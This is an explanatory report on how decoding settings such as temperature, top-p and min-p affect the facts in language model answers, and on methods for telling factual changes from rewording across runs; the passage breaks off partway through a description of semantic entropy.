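# How Decoding Settings Affect the Facts in Language Model Answers

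## How a model's words are chosen and which settings control the choice

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every piece that could follow, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. The pick usually involves chance, so identical requests can produce different answers. A few numbers, called decoding settings, control how much chance is involved and which pieces can be picked. The best known is temperature. Developers choose these settings when they use a trained model.

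People ask language models for birth dates, company histories and town populations, and some collect the answers into profiles. They have a practical reason to care whether a different temperature setting would have changed the facts or only the wording.

### From the prompt to the next word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It uses its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, to process the prompt's tokens and compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more, and nearly all of them are poor continuations of any given sentence.

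Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing these by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 66.5% would be chosen in about 665 of every 1,000 draws. It adds the token to the end of the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. These steps repeat until the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit. A run is one complete answer to one request.

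Each token the model draws becomes part of the text from which it computes all later probabilities. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) write the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. If one run of a biography draws "sculptor" where another drew "chemist", the schools, employers and prizes that come next will tend to be a sculptor's. A single draw can therefore change many later statements, although most draws affect only the wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "She" or "In".

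### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. There is an equivalent form that is easier to use when the probabilities at T = 1 are at hand. Dividing a logit by T is the same as raising the probability to the power 1/T, apart from a factor that all tokens share and that cancels out:

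pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, and at T = 2 it takes the square root. In both cases it then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Squaring increases the relative differences between tokens, while taking square roots reduces them. For example, a token twice as likely as another at T = 1 is four times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as likely at T = 2. The tokens keep the same ranking at every positive temperature.

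The formula can't be used at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Sebastian Raschka writes in an explainer on sampling that many services, by convention, treat a zero as a request for greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. This is a natural choice because the top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001.

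Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without looking ahead, so the complete answer may not be the most probable one. A slightly less probable first word may lead to much more probable continuations. Holtzman and colleagues note that searching for the single most probable text is not computationally feasible.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Temperature alone leaves every token some chance of being chosen, however unlikely it is. The other common settings each use a different cutoff to remove unlikely tokens, then rescale the probabilities of the rest before one is chosen.

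Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 1 it gives the same choice as greedy decoding. A fixed k works poorly at some steps because the spread of probability across tokens changes from step to step. After "the chemical symbol for iron is", one token may hold nearly all the probability, so k = 50 keeps 49 bad candidates along with it. Hundreds of words are reasonable after "she enjoyed", and k = 5 excludes most of them.

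Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p, also called nucleus sampling, to deal with this. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, the set may hold two tokens at one step and several hundred at the next. Holtzman and colleagues wanted to cut off what they call the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text. They tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, on open-ended continuations of web pages and judged the results by fluency, variety and likeness to human writing. They did not compare whether the statements in the text were true, so their results are little evidence that top-p makes text either more or less accurate.

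Min-p is a newer setting, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) define in *Turning Up the Heat*. The software multiplies a base value by the probability of the most probable token and drops every token whose probability is below the product. With a base value of 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.90, and 0.02 when it has a probability of 0.20. The cutoff is therefore stricter when one token is much more probable than the rest. The paper recommends base values between 0.05 and 0.1.

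### The order of the steps

Temperature changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p use to filter tokens, so the order in which the software applies these settings matters. Raschka gives an example with five tokens whose probabilities at T = 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The table extends this example to two other temperatures and shows how many tokens each filter keeps when the software applies temperature first.

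| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.734 | 0.50 | 0.348 |
| Token B | 0.183 | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| Token C | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.191 |
| Token D | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.130 |
| Token E | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.085 |
| Kept by top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kept by top-p, p = 0.80 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Kept by min-p, base 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Top-k keeps the same three tokens throughout, because temperature does not alter the ranking. Top-p and min-p let in more tokens as the temperature rises, so a higher temperature both evens out the chances among the good candidates and admits worse ones. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual filters for this and proposes a replacement that sets its cutoff from the raw scores, before temperature has any effect. In the paper's measurements, more than 90% of the candidates were noise once the temperature passed 2, which is higher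 than most users set it.

Temperature is commonly applied before the filters. vLLM applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers, applies top-k, top-p and min-p first and temperature last, according to Debian's *LLAMA-SERVER(1)* manual page. In that order, the filters use the probabilities in the T = 1 column of the table, whatever the temperature. Two experiments can therefore report the same settings but draw from different sets of candidates. For example, at T = 2 with top-p at 0.80, token D has a 14% chance when temperature comes first and no chance when it comes last.

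The same manual page lists llama.cpp's defaults as T = 0.8, k = 40, p = 0.95 and a min-p base of 0.05. Changing only the temperature leaves the top-k, top-p and min-p filters on.

These settings act on the scores after the model has computed them and do not change its weights. Raschka concludes from this that they cannot add factual knowledge. They can still affect which of several candidate dates appears in the answer.

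### Three ways an answer can change

The software draws every token, whether "born" or "1951," with the same arithmetic, regardless of whether the token carries a fact or style. How a different draw changes the answer depends on where in the sentence it falls. Here is a short biography of an invented person, followed by three other runs of the same request.

- Ilse Brandvold was born in Bergen in 1951, trained as a chemist and founded a paint company in 1984.
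- A chemist by training, Ilse Brandvold was born in 1951 in Bergen. She set up a paint business in 1984.
- Ilse Brandvold was born in Bergen, trained as a chemist and founded a paint company in 1984.
- Ilse Brandvold was born in Bergen in 1957, trained as a chemist and founded a paint company in 1984.

A claim is one statement that a reader could check. The original contains five: her birthplace, her birth year, her training, the founding of the company and the year it was founded.

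The version that opens with "A chemist by training" is a paraphrase. It makes the same five claims as the original, but almost every phrase has moved or changed, so a program that compares the two texts word by word would report a large difference.

The version without a birth year is an omission. Its four claims all agree with the original and are true if the original is, and it does not deny that she was born in 1951. A reader who sees only this run does not learn the year, and a profile built from it has an empty field. One run is not enough to tell whether the year is missing because the model gives it little probability or because the sentence happened to be worded in a way that left no place for it.

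The version with 1957 differs from the original by only one digit, the smallest of the three changes, but it is the only one that contradicts the original. Brandvold cannot have been born in both years, so at least one of the two runs is wrong, and possibly both are.

When an answer changes at a higher temperature, the change may be harmless rewording, a loss of information or a false statement, and a long answer can easily contain all three. The amount of changed text doesn't show which of these happened. A measure of text similarity will rank the paraphrase above as the biggest change, even though it keeps the facts the same, and the contradiction as close to no change.

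### Accuracy and consistency

A contradiction between runs is a sign of error, but runs can also agree on a false claim. Accuracy is the share of answers or claims that are true. Consistency is the share of runs that agree on a claim, whether or not it is true. Suppose that Brandvold was born in 1951 and a model gives 1957 in all ten runs. Its consistency on the birth year is 100% and its accuracy is zero. Another model that gives 1951 in seven runs and 1957 in three is less consistent but far more accurate.

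Steady errors do occur in practice. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls them self-consistent errors and defines them as wrong greedy answers whose meaning is repeated in every sampled answer. The test compares the greedy answer with 15 further runs at T = 0.5 and counts paraphrases as agreement. Repeating a request under those conditions would never reveal such an error, because all the answers would agree.

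Temperature also affects accuracy and consistency differently. Lowering it shifts probability towards the token that is already most likely, so repeated runs tend to give the same answer. That answer is true only if the most likely token was the right one.

### The common advice

This report tests the belief that a temperature of 0 suits facts and a higher one suits creative work. In a help page on writing prompts that was still online in August 2026, OpenAI recommends 0 for most factual uses, such as data extraction and truthful question answering, but cautions that temperature is not the same as "truthfulness". In its API reference in early 2025, Anthropic recommended values closer to 0.0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and closer to 1.0 for creative ones, and warned that even 0.0 would not make results fully deterministic. Developers no longer have this choice with some newer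 models. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

The advice rests on a sensible argument. If training has made the true answer the most probable one, drawing any other answer can only do harm, and greedy decoding removes that risk. The argument doesn't cover questions whose most probable answer is false, or long answers, where many different sentences would be equally true.

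For a long time, there was little evidence about the effects of temperature. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, observe that prompting guides often give example temperatures for various tasks but "rarely cite any sources or provide empirical evidence". OpenAI changed its default from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without publishing a reason, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls the temperatures used in its evaluations a "best-guess". Renze and Guven cite a few earlier studies that found an effect on tasks such as engineering exams and writing code. Their own experiment, on multiple-choice problems, found no significant change in accuracy across temperatures from 0 to 1.

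## What the arithmetic of sampling predicts

The temperature formula predicts a result like Renze and Guven's for some questions but not others, depending on how the model divides probability among the possible answers before any decoding setting is applied.

### Two facts at four temperatures

Suppose every candidate answer is a single token, so one draw determines the answer. For a well-known fact, such as the capital of a large country, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and two wrong answers 0.06 and 0.04. For an uncertain fact, such as the birthplace of a minor painter, it gives the correct answer 0.35 and two wrong answers 0.40 and 0.25.

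At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities for the well-known fact are 0.8100, 0.0036 and 0.0016. They sum to 0.8152, so the correct answer's share rises to 0.99. At T = 2, the square roots are 0.949, 0.245 and 0.200. They sum to 1.394, so the correct answer's share falls to 0.68.

For the uncertain fact, squaring the probabilities gives 0.1600, 0.1225 and 0.0625, so the correct answer's probability becomes 0.1225/0.3450, or about 0.36. Taking square roots instead makes it 0.592/1.724, or about 0.34. Greedy decoding always picks the answer with probability 0.40, so it never produces the correct one.

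The table gives the correct answer's share in each case, alone and with two filters, when the software applies temperature first.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, no filter | 100% | 99.4% | 90.0% | 68.1% |
| Well-known, top-p = 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79.5% |
| Well-known, top-k = 2 | 100% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 79.5% |
| Uncertain, no filter | 0% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 34.3% |
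| Uncertain, top-p = 0.7 | 0% | 43.4% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Uncertain, top-k = 2 | 0% | 43.4% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

At T = 1, the well-known answer reaches the top-p threshold of 0.7 by itself, so the filter removes both alternatives. For the uncertain fact, it takes the top two tokens to reach 0.7, so the filter removes only the third, which has a probability of 0.25. Top-k = 2 also removes only the third. The correct answer becomes more likely because it happens to rank second. If it had ranked third, both filters would have reduced its probability to zero at every temperature in the table.

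A small difference in how top-p is defined can change the result. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines top-p to keep tokens only while their running total of probability stays at or below p. For the uncertain fact, that rule keeps only the 0.40 answer, so the model is wrong every time. Under the usual definition, the correct answer has a 47% chance at T = 1.

Chang and colleagues also explain why no single value of p suits a whole answer. When a model is uncertain about who wrote a film, it spreads its probability over several names, most of them wrong. It may spread probability similarly over the first word of the next sentence, where many choices are fine. Lowering p removes both wrong names and acceptable first words, because the filter uses only the probabilities.

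### Why greedy decoding makes some errors permanent

Temperature never reorders the candidates at a given step, so lowering it always increases the probability of the leading one. This makes a true statement more likely when the leading candidate is true, but at T = 0 a false leading candidate produces the error on every run.

This change can be abrupt. For the uncertain fact, the correct answer's share stays near 35% from T = 2 down to T = 0.5, rising very slightly because the third-ranked answer's share falls. It then drops to 32% at T = 0.2, 21% at T = 0.1 and 0% at T = 0. If the 0.40 answer had been the true one, lowering the temperature would raise accuracy from 37% at T = 2 to 46% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0.

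Greedy decoding can still be more accurate across many questions. Suppose the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.40 are true 40% of the time. On questions where the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, as for the uncertain fact, greedy decoding would be right 40% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 would be right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%, of the time. Under this assumption, the common advice to use T = 0 for facts is sound on average, but it doesn't prevent an error in a profile when the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability.

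Taking the most frequent answer from many runs has a similar limit. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that, for a fixed question with two possible answers, repetition strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) derives that, for any number of answers, a vote over enough runs is right only if the correct answer was already the most probable result of a single run. A large vote on the uncertain fact at T = 1 therefore returns the same wrong answer as T = 0, though the individual runs at least show that the model's answers were split.

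### How an early token commits the rest

Most facts take more than one token, so greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model is asked where Ilse Brandvold, the invented chemist, opened her first factory, and it gives Oslo a probability of 0.42, New York 0.30 and New Orleans 0.28. Two of these answers begin with the token "New", so that token has a probability of 0.58. Greedy decoding takes "New", then "York", and returns New York even though Oslo is more probable.

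Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of tokens at each step, but it can change the ranking of whole answers. At T = 0.5, the chance of starting with "Oslo" falls from 42% to 34.4%, because 0.42² is a smaller share of the sum of the squared probabilities than 0.42 was of the original total. New York rises to 35.1% and becomes the most probable answer. If Oslo is correct, lowering the temperature has made the model less accurate, even though Oslo was originally its most probable answer.

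*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that, in general, lowering the temperature at each token is different from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Sharpening complete answers means raising the probability of each one to a power, and a power of 2 would give Oslo 51%. Temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token before raising the sum to the power, so a token with several moderately likely continuations can be chosen more often than a token with one very likely continuation. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) works through an example of the same effect, in which answers that begin with a token whose continuations are all uncertain keep 31% of the probability at T = 0.5, against 21% when complete answers are sharpened.

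Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such turning points in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token of one answer, they substituted every alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the text 30 times from there. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first part of the answer, the most likely final result was Robin Tunney, who was correct. At token 34 the greedy answer named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and from then on the model was nearly certain to end with her.

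Greedy decoding gave the wrong name here, although the right one was the most likely outcome when the answer began. The model's confidence at the end was also misleading, because it reflected an earlier choice in the answer. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change of this kind in 32% of the answers from that question set, and in none of the answers to simple coin-flip puzzles. They analysed only 30 questions per task, so the rates are rough.

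A model can commit to an answer with its first word. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then gave reasons for that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason (the product is 9685). When Zhang and colleagues presented such false claims to GPT-4 separately, it labelled 87% of them false.

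The error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as at 0. This fits the arithmetic if the models gave the wrong first word most of the probability. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced errors far more, and eliminated them on one of the three sets of questions. These are 2023 models, and many current ones reason before they answer.

### One fact in several wordings

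A model can also favour the truth overall and still produce a false answer at T = 0, because it may divide the truth's probability among several wordings. Suppose someone was born in the Netherlands, and the model's next-token probabilities for the country are:

- "Netherlands" 0.30
- "Holland" 0.25
- "Belgium" 0.35
- "Denmark" 0.10

The two names for the right country, "Holland" and "Netherlands", have a combined probability of 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the most likely single token, so it answers "Belgium" on every run. Sampling at T = 1 gives the right country 55% of the time. A vote over many runs would also give the right country if "Holland" and "Netherlands" are counted as the same answer, but a vote that counts exact strings would return "Belgium".

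In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe this effect in multiple-choice tests. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and it gave the option "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability for the same question.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the split cannot change which option is chosen in such a test if the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. A well-known fact, with 0.90 on the top option and 0.06 on the next, easily meets this condition. A test that listed only "Netherlands" and "Belgium" would fail it, because the gap would be 0.05, with 0.35 on everything else.

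### Small risks over many claims

A biography or company profile contains dozens of claims. If each of 50 claims independently has a 0.98 chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Such answers would contain one error on average, and about 64% of them would contain at least one.

Temperature has a large effect on the share of answers that are free of errors. Suppose an answer makes 50 claims, and for each one the model gives the correct version a probability of 0.98 and a single wrong version 0.02 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the correct version's probability rises to 0.9996, and 98% of answers contain no errors. At T = 2, it falls to 0.875, and only about one answer in 800 contains no errors. This assumes that the correct version is the more probable one for all 50 claims. If it is less probable for one of them, greedy decoding gets the other 49 right and makes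 the same mistake in every run. Its accuracy per claim is 98%, the same as sampling at T = 1 in the first example, but no run is free of errors.

The independence assumption fails in several ways. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name gets many claims wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, the average accuracy can stay the same while more answers are entirely correct and a few are very bad. In the extreme case where the 50 claims in an answer are either all correct or all wrong, 98% of answers would be entirely correct and 2% entirely wrong.

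How much errors cluster seems to depend on the task. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people, written with greedy decoding. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but errors further back had no measurable effect. When the researchers put false details into the opening sentence and had the model continue, accuracy in the second sentence dropped only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over the rest of the biography did not drop.

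That is close to independence, but the altered details in their example were the day and year of an actor's birth, which have little bearing on a career. A wrong profession might affect later claims more. Zhao and colleagues did find that some claims are riskier than others. Accuracy fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. They argue that this was mainly because the model used up its most reliable facts and moved on to less certain ones. A figure of 0.98 for every claim is therefore too high for the later parts of a long answer.

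Errors spread much more in tasks that require long, exact output. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices and translating DNA sequences. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Harder problems could explain some of this, so they also edited the models' earlier output in the DNA task. Adding errors lowered later accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors in repetitive tasks were not independent.

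The calculation should count claims rather than tokens. This mostly avoids counting words that add no risk of their own, such as the "in" of "born in 1951". A common pessimistic argument applies the same multiplication to every token, which would make any long text almost certain to fail. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that most of the risk lies in a few decisive ones.

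### The unlikely tokens at high temperature

The two worked facts have only three candidates each, but a real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the sentence. Suppose 50,000 of these have a combined probability of 0.001, split equally, and the well-known fact's least likely candidate falls to 0.039 to make room. The chance of drawing a nonsense token is then 0.1% at T = 1, 1.7% at T = 1.2, 23% at T = 1.5 and 84% at T = 2. Each nonsense token remains very unlikely, but a higher temperature raises the probability of all 50,000. At T = 2, the correct answer's probability is 11%, compared with 68% when there were only three candidates.

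Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to remove this unreliable tail. But when temperature is applied first, top-p = 0.7 would have to let in about 32,000 of the nonsense tokens at T = 2 to reach its threshold. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) counted the tokens that passed each filter in real models and found that top-p kept most of the vocabulary at T = 2. Top-k kept only about 50 tokens, but long texts sampled with it were still incoherent from the first paragraph. Once temperature has made their probabilities more equal, 50 candidates are too many at a step with only one good continuation.

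Drawing one improper token also makes drawing another more likely. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) uses a simple model of this, in which improper tokens are individually unlikely but very numerous. In the model, the share of improper tokens stays low as the temperature rises, then climbs quickly past a turning point. Experiments support the idea that unlikely tokens cause most of the accuracy loss. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), some models lost much of their accuracy between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, and the best truncation filter for each model restored it to within six points of its level at T = 0.7.

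### What experiments should find

For well-known facts, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 should have little effect. At T = 1, an answer with probability 0.90 changes in one run out of ten, but one with probability 0.999 changes in one out of 1,000. Chat models probably give many facts a probability near 0.999. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens. This number is about 1.5 for the well-known fact above and 2.9 for the uncertain one. Training Llama models to follow instructions and chat cut it by a factor of two to five, so decoding settings have fewer alternatives to act on. The number usually fell further as an answer went on.

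Answers about obscure facts should change more. At T = 1, 60% of runs on the uncertain fact differ from the greedy answer, and some of those changes correct an error. These changes may not show up in average accuracy, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found that correct answers with more evenly spread probabilities tended to start failing at lower temperatures, though the link was weak in GPT-4o-mini. They kept only questions that each model answered correctly at T = 0, so their experiment could detect losses but not gains.

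Above T = 1, accuracy should fall sharply once a substantial share of tokens are drawn from the tail, even on well-known facts. The temperature at which this happens should vary with the model and the filters. It should be lower for long answers than for short ones, because each additional token is another chance to draw a bad one.

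## Telling a changed fact from changed wording

To find out whether a decoding setting changes facts, researchers have to compare runs and decide which differences are factual. Ten runs of one request make 45 pairs, so most studies use a program to compare them. The simplest programs compare characters, and the most detailed compare individual claims. All of them make errors, some of which become more frequent as the temperature rises.

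### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match treats two texts as the same only if they are identical, usually after removing differences in capitalization and punctuation. A result of "same" is almost always right, but "different" is weak evidence that the fact changed, because every paraphrase also counts as different. Dates are a common example. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), many models ignored the date format specified in the prompt, and a search for the expected string failed when "11-11-1995" became "11th of November 1995".

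Exact match also gives all wrong dates the same score, whether they are slightly off or off by a century. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) found in *Time to Revisit Exact Match* that the most common error on questions about dates and durations was to be off by one.

Jaccard similarity gives partial credit. It takes two sets and divides the number of items they share by the number of items found in either:

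J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result ranges from 0 to 1. For whole answers, the items are usually the distinct words. The first biography of Ilse Brandvold, the invented chemist, has 16 distinct words. The version that changes 1951 to 1957 shares 15 of them, and the two biographies contain 17 distinct words in total, so their similarity is 15/17, or 0.88. The version without a birth year scores 15/16, or 0.94. The paraphrase keeps every fact but shares only 11 of 22 words, so it scores 0.50, the lowest of the three.

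The sets can also hold names or facts. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) gives an example with two runs about ancient Babylon. One lists Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and the other lists Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Only Hammurabi matches exactly, so the similarity is 1/4, although the runs share two of the three entities.

### Embedding similarity

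An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. They count two texts as a match if the cosine is above a chosen threshold. In Giordano and Razniewski's example, "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" match at a threshold of 0.95. Two of the three names in the first run and both names in the second then have a match, so the average share of names matched is 83.3%.

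Embedding similarity handles paraphrases well, but it mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. An embedding model can rate "born in 1931" and "born in 1913" as nearly identical, since they differ only in the order of two digits. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured this error on 1,000 pairs, each made up of a correct answer and a version with only the key fact changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, so a threshold of 0.90 would count a typical contradiction as agreement.

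Numbers seem to be especially hard for embedding models. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, the rate was 50%. This is only indirect evidence about birth years, because Deng and colleagues left out dates and judging which number is larger is harder than noticing that two numbers differ.

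*Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) reports that embeddings also confuse similar terms with equivalent ones in medical labels, and recommends using entailment models or language models instead.

### Two-way entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two statements in order and returns one of three labels: entailment, neutral or contradiction. Running it in both directions can separate the different ways in which two runs may differ:

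- In a paraphrase, each statement entails the other.
- In an omission, the fuller statement entails the shorter one, but the shorter one does not entail the fuller one.
- In a contradiction, both directions get the label "contradiction".
- If each statement contains something that the other lacks, both directions are neutral.

Many studies keep only the first distinction and record everything else as "different", which puts omissions and contradictions in the same group.

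An entailment model needs the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of France but entails nothing on its own. These models also tend to treat answers of unequal length as different even when they mean the same thing. Hoche and colleagues paired correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and the pairs scored only 0.29 on average, where 1 means full equivalence. Models also merge answers that they should keep separate. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reviewed 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong.

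McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entailment and embeddings. A person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions by meaning, and the researchers counted how often each method agreed with that person on whether two answers meant the same thing. Entailment agreed on 80% to 89% of pairs and embeddings on 60% to 82%. With the best settings, embeddings came close to entailment, but their agreement depended heavily on the threshold. For questions with several different answers, loosening the threshold lowered agreement from 82% to 66%.

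### AI judges and their error rates

Researchers can instead give a general-purpose language model the question and the answers and ask it whether the answers mean the same thing. This method works better with odd formats, but its measured error rates vary widely.

The highest agreement comes from *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), where people reviewed 1,072 pairs of question wordings that an automatic check had accepted as paraphrases. They agreed with the check on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the test, but these figures don't show how many good paraphrases the check had rejected. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a panel of five AI judges marked answers against a reference and agreed with human reviewers on 184 of 200, or 92%. Out of 57 answers, a single judge in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) rejected eight correct ones and accepted one incorrect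 one. The judges in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had the harder job of grouping five answers by meaning and scoring the group. They matched the human score exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%.

These errors can make temperature seem to affect the facts when it doesn't. Suppose the facts never change, and a judge wrongly reports a change in 10% of pairs with different wording but never in identical pairs. If 20% of pairs have different wording at T = 0, the judge reports a change in 2% of all pairs. If every pair has different wording at T = 1, it reports a change in 10%. A reader would conclude that raising the temperature had made the facts five times less stable. Having people check a sample at each temperature, rather than one sample overall, would reveal the problem.

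### Splitting answers into claims

The measures so far give one result for each pair of texts, which suits one-sentence answers. But two runs of a biography can agree on forty claims and conflict on one. For longer answers like these, a language model can rewrite each run as a list of single claims. A program then pairs claims about the same attribute, such as the birth year, and compares their values. It counts the claims that match, those that conflict and those that appear in only one run.

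For the Brandvold biographies, this method counts no change for the paraphrase, one omission for the version without a birth year, and one contradiction for the version that gives the year as 1957.

For values such as dates and sums of money, the last step can be an exact match if a program first converts them to a standard form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found support for this in mathematics problems, where rules that simplified each expression before comparing it ranked models about as consistently across prompts as an AI judge did.

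Splitting answers into claims is fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated its source. Another 13 made no sense on their own, usually because a word such as "she" no longer had a name to refer to. The check for *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 passages (9%), most of them minor, including slight shifts of meaning and claims that should have been split further.

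When splitting is incomplete, a program may accept a compound claim that is only partly supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that the number of claims also affects the score. Suppose another run gives 1986 as the year Brandvold founded the company. The runs agree on four of five claims (80%) if the founding and its year count separately, but on three of four (75%) if they count as one claim. Comparisons between temperatures therefore need to use the same splitting method.

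### Why omissions need their own count

A single similarity score for claims does not distinguish omissions from contradictions. Jaccard similarity gives the version without a birth year 4/5, or 0.80, and the version with 1957 4/6, or 0.67. But a run that left out the birth year and added a prize would also score 4/6, without contradicting the original. In Giordano and Razniewski's data, one run produced 14 facts about Hammurabi and another produced 40, including all 14. Their Jaccard similarity is only 0.35, although the shorter list contradicts nothing in the longer one.

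The two kinds of change also need different denominators. Suppose that in ten runs, five give Brandvold's birth year as 1951, one gives 1957 and four leave it out. The consistency of 1951 is 50% across all runs but 83% across the six that give a year. The first figure is how often a reader will see that year, and the second is how often the runs that give a year agree on it. If a higher temperature made the model leave the year out more often, the first figure would fall while the second could stay the same. More runs can fill in a missing year, but settling a contradiction requires a source outside the model.

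### Semantic entropy

Most of these measures compare runs two at a time. Semantic entropy summarises a set of runs in one number, which is higher when the runs spread over more meanings. The best-known version, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50.
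2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none, it starts a new one.
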